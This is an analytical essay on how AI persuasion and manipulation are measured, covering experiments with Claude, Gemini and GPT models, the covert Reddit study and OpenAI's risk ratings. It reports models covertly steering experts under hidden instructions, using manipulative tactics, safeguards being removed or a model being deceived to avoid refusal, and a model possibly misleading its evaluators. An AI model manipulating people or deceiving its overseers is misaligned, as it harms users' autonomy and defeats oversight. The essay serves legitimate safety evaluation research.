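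Volume matters to the inability argument because it is easy to produce. Almost any language model, including those that fail every technical test, can write 300 words faster than a person can. A weak model may lack enough plausible material to fill those words, but the experiments across many models suggest that this reduces its persuasive effect without coming close to eliminating it. No one varied a weak model's writing speed here, so it remains uncertain whether a small open model writing at full speed would beat a human debater.

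### Donations, and what was left months later

In the last experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave more on average.

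It is less clear that volume explains the donation results. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, and the donation experiment did not include a slowed-down AI. They told Claude to describe the concrete results of a donation, a tactic that had worked in that earlier research, so Claude may have benefited from better instructions. Donors also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers, which could reflect real social skill or people thinking well of a partner who had just convinced them.

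The effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new bonus, and the researchers could not detect that people who had talked to Claude gave more than anyone else. A single conversation can therefore win a vote or a payment soon afterwards more easily than it can change someone's views permanently.

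The setting also favoured AI in some ways. All the conversations were in text, a language model's normal medium, whereas canvassers and debaters mostly work by speaking. The listeners were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and they did not know their partners. A friend or a family doctor might do much better than a debater. The policies were all British and the donation was at most £1, so the results are weak evidence about decisions where people have much more to lose.

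### Technical skill at the same dates

Unlike the Claude 3.5 Sonnet study, these experiments allow the comparison, because they include experts and the technical record of the period is better. METR made its inability argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, during the early conversations. The argument covered the following six months, which is almost exactly when the rest of the experiments took place.

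Claude Opus 4.6 allows an even closer comparison because the same model was assessed on both persuasion and research. It raised more money than the professional canvassers, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe it as their most consistently persuasive model, yet Anthropic argued that it could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. On those two results, the abilities were decoupled in level, with Opus 4.6 above professional level at text persuasion and below junior level at research.

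But the two activities also differ in length. A researcher's job lasts for months, while the donation conversations had a median length of ten minutes. Models do much better on short technical tasks than on long ones, so Opus 4.6 might have beaten many professionals at ten minutes of programming. The persuasion equivalent of a research job would be something like running a fundraising campaign for a year, including deciding whom to approach and keeping donors, and no AI was asked to do this in these experiments.

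Opus 4.6 also did not fail its technical tests, most of which had become too easy for it. So the clearest evidence that persuasive and technical ability can be at different levels comes from a model that no developer could have called unable to persuade on the grounds that it failed such tests. For models that do fail them, the comparisons with humans are weaker evidence, because they involve short messages by small and old models or quiz conversations against amateur persuaders.

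### Experts who followed an AI agent

People may also adopt an AI's view while working with it, without being told that it is trying to persuade them. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to analyse a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme with help from the coding agent Claude Code. The specialists then recommended either extending the programme to all farms or ending it.

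The analysis involved four decisions about method, each with two defensible options (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). Analysts had to choose, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to weight all farms equally or give large producers more weight. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour.

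A hidden instruction told the agent which side to take. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the instruction also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This figure is a share of decisions, though some news coverage reported it as a share of participants. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express the effect as a difference of 72 percentage points. If analysts follow the agent equally often whichever option it favours, they choose option A in 86% of cases when it favours A and in 14% when it favours B.

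*Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when Claude then argued for the other. The effect on the final recommendation was much less certain, at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A model given only the coin flips could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory, and the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started.

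Few analysts showed awareness of this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. If a safety case relies on human experts to check an AI's work, asking those experts whether the AI had swayed them would reveal very little.

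The experiment had no human adviser, so the 86% does not show that the AI was more persuasive than a person would have been. The analysts might have followed a competent colleague just as often, especially since both options were reasonable and the analysts had no personal stake in the farms. Someone who ran such a cooperative might have argued back.

This kind of influence also depends on technical skill much more than a political conversation does. The analysts had good reason to trust a system that was writing their code and running their numbers. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Analysts would soon stop trusting an agent that kept producing broken code, or would never use it in the first place. Failing technical tests is therefore evidence that a model is less dangerous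 as an influence on expert work, but it is poor evidence about whether the model can win an argument over immigration.

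## Ethical and practical limits on testing manipulation with people

A developer could measure a model's persuasiveness directly instead of guessing it from technical scores. Hacking ability is easy to measure directly, because an evaluator can run a thousand capture-the-flag attempts overnight and have a program check every answer.

A manipulation test needs a new person for nearly every data point. The evaluator has to pay these people and get their consent, and an ethics board has to review the plan because the experiment is designed to mislead participants. Someone who learns at the end that the chatbot had a hidden aim will probably be warier next time, so the evaluator has to recruit new people to test the next model.

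Gausen ranks the available methods roughly from cheapest to most expensive: refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model agrees to influence someone; conversations with simulated users; attacks by expert testers; monitoring of real chat logs; and randomised experiments with people. Some effects also take weeks to appear, so a short experiment would miss them. In a month-long AISI experiment with 3,500 people, participants came to seek AI companionship more while enjoying it less.

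### Google DeepMind's experiments with invented products

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. An internal ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

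Participants first rated their view of a choice from 0 to 100. They then either talked to the model for at least five turns or, in the control condition, read cards. Afterwards they rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments compared a persuasive chatbot with persuasive text.

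The researchers gave each of the two versions of the chatbot a hidden goal. With explicit steering, they also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. With non-explicit steering, they left out that instruction and told the model not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

To keep the experiments harmless, the researchers made up most of what was at stake. People in the finance experiments believed they were trying out an investment platform, and divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between two fictitious funds, one steady and one risky. In the health experiments they chose between two fictitious supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a slower one that didn't. The charities that asked for donations in the policy experiments were also fictitious, and the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so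 that they couldn't look the charities up. Every participant was then debriefed with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood.

The results are odds ratios. In finance, 327 of the people who began on the opposite side from the explicitly steered model switched to its side, and 175 did not. Among the corresponding people who read cards, 153 switched and 282 did not.

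odds ratio = (327 / 175) / (153 / 282) = 3.44

After talking to the model, 65% switched, compared with 35% after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Strengthened an existing view | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
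| Strengthened an existing view | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Committed money | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

The model's advantage was largest in finance and smallest in health, where the non-explicit version was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that success in one domain does not predict success in another. In Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) gives this as a reason to test each high-stakes area separately.

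However, some of the contrast between domains comes from the cards. They strengthened the existing view of 17% of people in finance and 58% in health, perhaps because the health cards looked like reviews from other users. The explicitly steered model strengthened the existing view of 49% in finance and 59% in health. The model therefore looks far more effective in finance when compared with the cards, but somewhat more effective in health by raw percentages. Less persuasive health cards would have made the same model look more manipulative.

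Safety training may also have made the model less persuasive on health. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in caution about health made it less engaging to talk to. If so, the low health scores partly reflect how Google trained the model to behave on medical subjects, and a user who got around that training might get different results.

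Results also varied by country. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because these comparisons pooled people who had talked to the model with people who had read cards, they show that the populations responded differently to the whole task, not that Gemini's advantage was larger in one country.

### Efficacy and propensity

Efficacy is whether a model's attempts to influence people work, and propensity is how often it makes them. To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% without it.

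Using manipulative tactics more than three times as often made no detectable difference to what people believed or did about the policies. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone. They also did not correct these correlations for the number of tests they ran.

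*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) describes a trial in which 233 people faced financial and emotional decisions. An AI agent with only a hidden aim swayed people about as well as one that also had established psychological tactics. An evaluator who counted tactics would probably have rated the second agent as more dangerous.

In health, explicit steering did make a difference, as 55% of people switched sides with it and 41% without it. The researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, so it is unclear whether tactics caused the difference. The non-explicit version was also instructed not to deceive anyone, and that instruction may have mattered more.

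The efficacy figures, like those from other persuasion experiments, include the effect of honest arguments, so the share due to manipulation is unknown. Someone may have moved money into the risky fund because the model frightened them about inflation or because it explained the fund clearly.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

People in a laboratory study know they are being observed and may behave differently as a result. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided this problem by not telling the people they studied. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to a comment that changes their view.

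An unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. For most posts, a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote 16 possible replies. A model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model first read up to 100 of the author's earlier contributions and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it was posted.

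Comments written with the personal details earned a delta 18% of the time, and those written without them 17%. Human comments earned one about 3% of the time. A version of GPT-4o trained to imitate the forum's successful comments earned one only 9% of the time, which is consistent with the failure of imitation in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study.

The human figure makes the AI look better than it should because it covers everyone who replied to a post, including people who dashed off a sentence. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts from the analysis because they had been deleted. Still, the version with personal details had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's experts, users with a long record of earning deltas. A delta may not reflect a lasting change in belief, since giving one takes almost no effort.

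The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried more about the forum, whose members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

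The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. But the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explained in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in research are doing the researchers a service and have to know about even small risks.

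The researchers also deceived a model. In their instructions for profiling users, they told it that those users had given informed consent, presumably to stop it from refusing. They also told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media printed the text in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan beforehand, called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not legally binding. After the complaint, the lead researcher received a formal warning, though the university at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, the researchers decided not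 to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews.

I doubt that many universities will now approve a similar experiment, and the objections to this one were sound. But without such experiments, evaluators lose evidence of how people react when they are arguing in their own time and suspect nothing, which informed volunteers can't provide. Fraudsters and propagandists don't need ethical approval, so they may learn more than evaluators about what works.

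### Simulated listeners, model judges and small stakes

Simulated listeners remove the ethical problem because no real person reads the replies. Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to models that played participants with different levels of knowledge and stubbornness, which let the researchers push Gemini to behave worse than they could allow with people. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies with explicit steering and 22.3% without it, both more than twice the rates with human participants. The researchers think real and simulated people behaved differently in the conversations, so a simulation can give the wrong figure even for how often the model uses manipulative tactics.

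Simulation is even less reliable for measuring efficacy. An evaluator could greatly change Cheng and You's results by choosing a different model as the listener.

An AI judge can also replace human readers in reviewing thousands of transcripts. Akbulut and colleagues' judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it agreed with human labels only 57.3% of the time on a set of borderline replies.

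The human labels were part of the problem. When specialists reviewed a small sample of borderline replies, their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the lay labellers was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Even specialists may not be able to settle whether a particular sentence is a fair warning or an appeal to fear, whereas in a capture-the-flag test it is clear whether the model captured the flag.

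Researchers can also avoid experimenting on people by testing models on old conversations. OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, according to Retraction Watch. But the people who wrote those posts can't report whether a new reply would have changed their minds.

The most convincing substitute is a real decision with little at stake. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most a participant could lose was a small bonus, which would go to a good cause. A donation is much better evidence of influence on behaviour than a rating on a scale. But donating a small bonus is very different from handing over savings or a password, and no ethics board would let researchers measure how often a model can persuade people to do that when they could really lose the money.

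### Refusals that look like inability

A model can also score badly on a manipulation test because it declines to take part. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults that show how misleading that score can be.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people with ratings between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and MIT's ethics committee ruled the studies exempt. Everyone who had heard a model promote a theory then had a second conversation, in which another copy of a model corrected the false claims.

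In the first study, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. It raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when promoting it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The ordinary version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards hid almost none of its ability to persuade.

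The last study compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. The researchers gave all of them permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote a theory | Conversations in which it tried | Change in belief (points) | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

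GPT-5.2 rarely tried to promote the conspiracy theories, which an evaluator who saw only the change in belief could mistake for inability. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. It also lowered belief by 14 points when instructed to raise it, so it was clearly able to change people's minds. With about 160 people in each group, GPT-5.2 promoted a theory in only about 34 conversations, too few to judge how well it can do so.

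The third study shows how much refusals can distort an average. The researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to promote theories using only accurate claims, and belief rose by about 4.5 points, much less than before. But in 14.8% of conversations the model did not advocate the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. The figures imply a rise of about 7.8 points when it did:

average change = 0.852 × 7.8 + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.5

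One conversation in seven lowers the average effect by nearly half. The truth instruction also made the model less effective when it complied, so refusals explain only part of the drop from 11.9 points.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is good news about safety, but it supports an argument from trustworthiness rather than inability. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a developer relies on trustworthiness when a model could mislead people but declines to. That protection lasts only until someone removes it. The researchers who tested GPT-5.2 had also tested GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, but they did not do the same for GPT-5.2. Anyone with modest skill can try to remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, so a safety case built on inability needs a test of the model with its refusals trained away.

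Someone could also get a model to comply without changing its safeguards, by asking for something that sounds harmless. Conversations with GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories even when nearly all of its claims were accurate, because a model can select true facts that suggest a false conclusion. A safeguard that checks for false claims would miss these conversations.

### What a low score can rule out

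An experiment with willing volunteers can establish that a model influences people. It is much worse at establishing that a model can't, partly because small effects need very large samples. In the Google DeepMind policy experiments, 14.7% of people offered a donation after talking to the explicitly steered model and 12.1% after reading cards. The difference was not statistically significant with about 1,200 people in each condition. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual standard of significance, the number needed is about

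people per condition = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With these two rates, that comes to nearly 2,700 people per condition for one topic and one model, more than twice as many as the researchers had.

A null result still limits how large the effect could be. In health, 9.7% of people who read cards gave up money for a trial of the supplement. Given the interval around the model's odds ratio, the model's rate could be anywhere from slightly below that to about 14%. This rules out a doubling of sales but not an extra four customers in every hundred, which would be worth a great deal to a fraudster who can reach a million people.

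The ceiling applies only to people and situations like those in the experiment. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who firmly believed or rejected a theory, and neither they nor Akbulut and colleagues set out to test especially vulnerable people. Gemini 3 Pro barely beat printed cards at selling supplements with explicit steering, yet it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 points. There was no printed-card comparison for the 16-point rise, and Google upgraded the model during the study. Still, a developer who had tested only supplements would have had little warning of the rise.

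Ethical rules also keep researchers from testing the most important cases. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Since researchers may not inflict such harm, they have to measure milder outcomes and extrapolate. The results could overstate the risk, because people may be more careful with their savings than with a bonus, or understate it, because a fraudster has weeks to win someone's trust. King reports that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test manipulation ethically where the stakes are higher, such as in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

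Debriefing has a similar drawback. The corrective conversations in Costello and colleagues' first study lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving participants less convinced than when they arrived. The researchers were ethically obliged to correct the false beliefs, so nobody knows how long those beliefs would have lasted.

Laboratory tests can also exaggerate a model's influence, because participants agree to sit through an argument that they might ignore at home. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a far smaller effect from a chatbot that argued covertly over two months than from one openly persuasive conversation. A low laboratory score is therefore weak evidence, because it could understate or overstate the danger and the test doesn't show which.

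A low persuasion score would be stronger evidence of inability if the evaluator had removed the model's refusals, tried several instructions and added a reward model to choose among its drafts, and if large samples on several topics still showed no effect. Some models would probably produce that result. The least coherent ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2024 experiment, for example, persuaded nobody, and a developer could reasonably argue that a model like that cannot persuade people. But if a developer has never tested a fluent model with human participants, it has no measurement of the model's persuasiveness, and scores on hacking and biology tests don't provide one.

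## How developers have rated persuasion beside cyber and biology

Between August 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI rated a series of models on how dangerous they were in several fields, including persuasion. Google did the same for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. These ratings are judgements by company staff, who may want to release the model. But the staff can test versions without the usual refusals, and they ran persuasion and technical tests on the same model in the same period, which outside researchers have seldom done.

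### OpenAI's four scales

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four categories of catastrophic risk to track: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). Tests of deception and social engineering counted as persuasion. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below.

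OpenAI wrote that capabilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate, which is partly why it kept the categories separate. A rise in any one category was therefore enough to trigger its commitments, and a model's overall rating was its highest in any category. OpenAI admitted that the boundaries between levels were speculative.

OpenAI published the ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The table draws on the *GPT-4o System Card*, the card for o1, the *o3-mini System Card* (2025), the *Deep research System Card* and the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025).

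| Model | Persuasion | CBRN | Autonomy | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Medium (borderline) | Low | Low | Low |
| o1 (December 2024) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deep research (February 2025) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

Persuasion is the only category in which all five models received a medium rating. GPT-4o was rated medium only in persuasion. Cybersecurity was the last category in which any model was rated medium, and the first model to receive that rating was deep research, a version of OpenAI's o3 adapted for browsing the web.

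GPT-4o shows how a developer can go wrong by inferring that a model is safe in general because it fails technical tests. Its persuasion rating alone raised its overall rating from low to medium, so OpenAI would have rated it low if it had run only the technical tests. The difference had little practical effect, because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models with either rating.

#### The evidence on GPT-4o

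OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 capture-the-flag exercises, with ten attempts at each. The model solved 19% of the exercises at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and acquire resources, although it completed some of the steps.

OpenAI tested persuasion by comparing articles and chatbot conversations by GPT-4o with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just over a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. A model exactly as persuasive as the professionals would win about six of the twelve, so this is weak evidence of equality unless OpenAI counted only clear wins.

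GPT-4o's voice did worse than its text. OpenAI measured the voice's effect on the party preferences of more than 3,800 people in states without a competitive Senate race. Its audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by people, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of talking to a person. OpenAI rated the voice version low, so the same model had different persuasion ratings for text and voice.

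Even by the lower voice result, GPT-4o was much nearer to human level in persuasion than in hacking, where it failed four in five exercises meant for teenagers. The two skills are decoupled in the sense that they are at different levels relative to humans, and one organisation measured both in the same model.

### What "medium" meant in each category

The order in which the categories reached medium is weaker evidence than the raw scores, because the four scales set very different standards. The table paraphrases OpenAI's 2023 definitions.

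| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Matches someone able to change opinion across a whole country |
| Cybersecurity | Roughly doubles the speed of skilled operators on key tasks | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help |
| CBRN | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Lets someone with basic training create a threat, or helps an expert develop a new one |
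| Autonomy | Reliably completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does simple coding tasks | Carries out open-ended research tasks that are a real step towards improving itself |

To be rated medium in persuasion, a model needed only to match an ordinary person, but in cybersecurity it had to be useful to a professional. A model was therefore likely to reach medium in persuasion first, even if its abilities were equally advanced in both.

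OpenAI set the standard low because strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation, while a model can produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI compared a medium model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which could help with scams or a political campaign. In the two-threshold model, this implies that harm from persuasion begins at a lower level of skill because volume makes up for quality. But OpenAI was willing to release medium models, so it evidently did not think the danger at that level was severe.

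The standard for high persuasion was far above medium, and there was no obvious way to test for it, since an experiment that asks volunteers to rate a policy cannot compare a chatbot with a national political leader. In practice, OpenAI used a lower standard, keeping o3-mini at medium because it did not outperform top human writers. By that standard, the AI systems that beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments would have been strong candidates for a high rating if OpenAI had still been rating persuasion.

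People can also apply these definitions to a model and reach quite different conclusions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls scoring GPT-4-Turbo, a model from November 2023, on a scale where 1 is low and 2 is medium. He gave it 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion, his lowest score in any category. Persuasion was the highest of OpenAI's ratings for GPT-4o, which was released the following year. Mowshowitz didn't have OpenAI's test results, and the models differ, but the disagreement shows how much a rating depends on judgement.

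### Scores that moved in opposite directions

Models differ more in their results on the underlying tests than in their ratings. For persuasion, OpenAI relied partly on two games in which a model tries to influence GPT-4o. In MakeMeSay, the model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o guessing what the word is. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should spend it sensibly.

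GPT-4.5 and deep research came out in the same month and had opposite strengths. The table shows deep research's results without web access, except on the coding test, where access made no difference.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag, college level | 16% | 55% |
| Capture-the-flag, professional level | 2% | 47% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 38% | 68% |
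| MakeMeSay, games won | 72% | 24% |
| MakeMePay, conversations with a payment | 57% | 36% |

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the tests in the framework. Yet it had the best MakeMeSay score of the models compared. Ranking these two models by their hacking scores would have put them in the wrong order for both persuasion games.

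A month earlier, a version of o3-mini without safety training had won 73% of its MakeMeSay games, and OpenAI remarked that "model intelligence appears to correlate with success on this task". But deep research, which was much better at hacking and coding, then did worse than GPT-4o.

The difference may come from how OpenAI trained the models. OpenAI described reasoning models such as o3 as suited to complex science and logic problems. It described GPT-4.5 as the product of a larger round of initial training, with more knowledge and a better sense of what users want. Deep research also writes long, structured reports, which is a poor style for coaxing someone into saying a particular word. The difference fits the suggestion that training on tasks with checkable answers improves technical skill faster than conversational skill. However, the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison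 to show that this kind of training was the cause.

These games also measure a narrow kind of influence. The ranking in MakeMePay depends on what counts as success. GPT-4.5 received payments most often of the models compared, but it asked for small sums such as $2 or $3. Deep research received payments less often but extracted 21% of all the money available, the most of any model. The two figures for deep research imply an average payment of about

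$100 × 0.21 / 0.36 = $58

The version of o3-mini without safety training was paid in 79% of conversations but extracted only 9% of the money, or about $11 each time it was paid. Whether someone would prefer it to deep research might depend on their goal, since a charity may want many small donations and a fraudster may want larger sums.

Success against GPT-4o may not predict success with people either. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o at MakeMeSay, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o persuaded people slightly more than GPT-4.5 did.

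OpenAI's tests with human judges hardly distinguished the models. In one test, models wrote replies to old posts from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and evaluators rated how persuasive these and real users' replies were from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and deep research performed similarly, each with an 80–90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human reply. In another test, people chose between two short political messages, and o1 beat GPT-4o only 53.3% of the time.

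Hacking scores rose sharply over the same series of models. GPT-4o solved none of the college-level exercises in its system card, and deep research solved more than half, though OpenAI changed the set of exercises in between. If persuasion had improved as much as hacking, the forum test should have shown some sign of it. But a rating from 1 to 5 is coarse, and the evaluators were judging arguments addressed to someone else.

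### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

By February 2025, OpenAI was reconsidering its approach to these tests. It wrote in the cards for deep research and GPT-4.5 that it was doing so because the real risk depends on how a campaign tailors, spreads and repeats its messages, as well as on how persuasive the text is. The influence operations OpenAI had found on its own platform often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which none of the tests measured. OpenAI had also noted that deep research was a poor choice for mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive and wordy.

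Two months later, OpenAI dropped the category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, lists only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. Persuasion is not among them, nor among the research categories, which cover risks that need further study before OpenAI can track them. The framework also abolished the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its decisions, so the earlier persuasion ratings would have lost their meaning anyway.

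To be tracked under the new rules, a risk must meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure capabilities that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- the harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- nobody could have caused it on that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021;
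- people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible remedy.

OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit its criteria, and pointed to its definition of severe harm without explaining which criteria persuasion fails. It may fail on severity, since a manipulated election need not kill anyone. It may also fail on measurability, because an average change of a few points in people's opinions does not measure how close a model is to causing a disaster. Novelty is less of an obstacle, since propagandists in 2021 could hire writers but could not afford enough of them to hold a private conversation with every voter.

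OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through the document that sets out how its models should behave, a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was not "the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

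#### Critics and defenders

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a report for the magazine *Fortune*, collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, objected that the change ignores context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or in authoritarian states. OpenAI's experiments would not have detected such a difference, because they compared average effects on adults who had agreed to take part.

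Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a more general danger that companies might stop prioritising a risk just as their models approached it. The published ratings don't show whether this happened with persuasion, because models were rated medium from GPT-4o onwards and could have become much more persuasive without leaving that level.

Mowshowitz made the most detailed case against the change. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the harm from ordinary propaganda. But OpenAI had defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, and he argued that society could not cope with a model with that ability. He thought the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out was the fifth criterion, which requires harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. He argued that this criterion misses how persuasion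 works, because people might be unable to stop a harmful campaign if it had persuaded them not to. A very persuasive model could also convince its evaluators that it was not very persuasive.

This argument is strongest for a level of persuasion far beyond what any experiment has shown. It is a weaker objection to how OpenAI treated the models it had in 2025, whose effects were modest and mostly faded. Mowshowitz replies that such a framework is meant to track a risk before it becomes a problem, and a company that has stopped measuring the risk may not notice when it does.

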